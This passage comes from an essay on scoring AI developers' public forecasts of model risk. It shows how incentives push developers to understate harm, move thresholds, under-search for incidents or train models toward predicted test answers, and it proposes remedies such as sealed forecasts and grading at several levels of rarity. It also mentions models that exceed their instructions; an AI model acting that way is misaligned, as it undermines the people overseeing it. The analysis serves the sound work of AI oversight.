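A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing except the score. A developer also benefits when people believe its model is safe. Suppose it believes a harm has probability q, and stating a probability p costs it an extra cp in delays and lost business. With the Brier score, its expected cost is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) + cp

This is lowest at p = q − c/2, or at zero if that is negative. If c is 0.1, a developer that believes the probability is 10% does best by stating 5%, and one that believes it is 1% does best by stating zero. With the same c, the log score keeps the best statements closer to the developer's beliefs, at about 9.2% and 0.91%, because the penalty is infinite if an event given zero probability happens. But that penalty is a weak deterrent if the developer doesn't expect anyone to enforce it after a catastrophe.

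Developers also choose the questions. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons in the same report where it assessed its models against them. thezvi considers most of the new wording reasonable but expects companies to modify a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. An outside body could reduce this freedom by setting the questions before the developer sees the results and deciding how the questions resolve.

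Developers also partly control the outcomes they forecast. A company that predicts fewer than ten serious incidents can make the prediction come true by looking for them less carefully. If a company instead forecasts a 30% chance of a serious failure and then fixes the cause, it can appear to have been too pessimistic. It could avoid this by giving one probability for releasing the model as it is and another for releasing it after the fix, although only the forecast for the option it chose could be scored.

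Publishing forecasts creates further opportunities for gaming. A developer who knows the test questions could run them secretly, or train the model until it gives the predicted answers. Chan suggests limiting the forecaster's computing power, time, access to the model and knowledge of the tests. It would also help if the developer deposited sealed forecasts with an outsider before the tests, and the outsider published all of them afterwards, including the failures.

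Chan also warns that a regulator who penalizes underestimates of a model's capabilities more heavily than overestimates will encourage developers to overestimate. As possible remedies, he suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction and penalizing developers who consistently overestimate. The second remedy needs a long record of forecasts, since a single overestimate may be an honest mistake.

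### From common failures to rare ones

A developer that forecasts common misbehavior well can still be bad at forecasting catastrophe. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT covered behaviors frequent enough to measure, and the 2022 tournament found no clear link between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risk. A rare disaster may also have a different cause from everyday failures, such as a capability that models acquire suddenly.

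For this reason, a bad forecasting record is more informative than a good one. A developer that repeatedly underestimates how often its model exceeds its instructions has shown that it doesn't know the model well, so its claims about rarer behavior deserve less trust. Accurate forecasts of these behaviors are only weak support for such claims, because rarer behavior is harder to forecast.

Graders could narrow the gap by scoring forecasts at several levels of rarity. A developer might use small samples to predict the rates of behaviors that occur about once in 100, 10,000 and a million uses, then check those predictions against much larger samples. If its errors grow from a factor of 1.5 to 5 and then 50, readers will know not to trust its claim about a one-in-a-billion event. If the errors stay small, the claim is more credible, although every sample could still miss a failure that depends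 on new circumstances.
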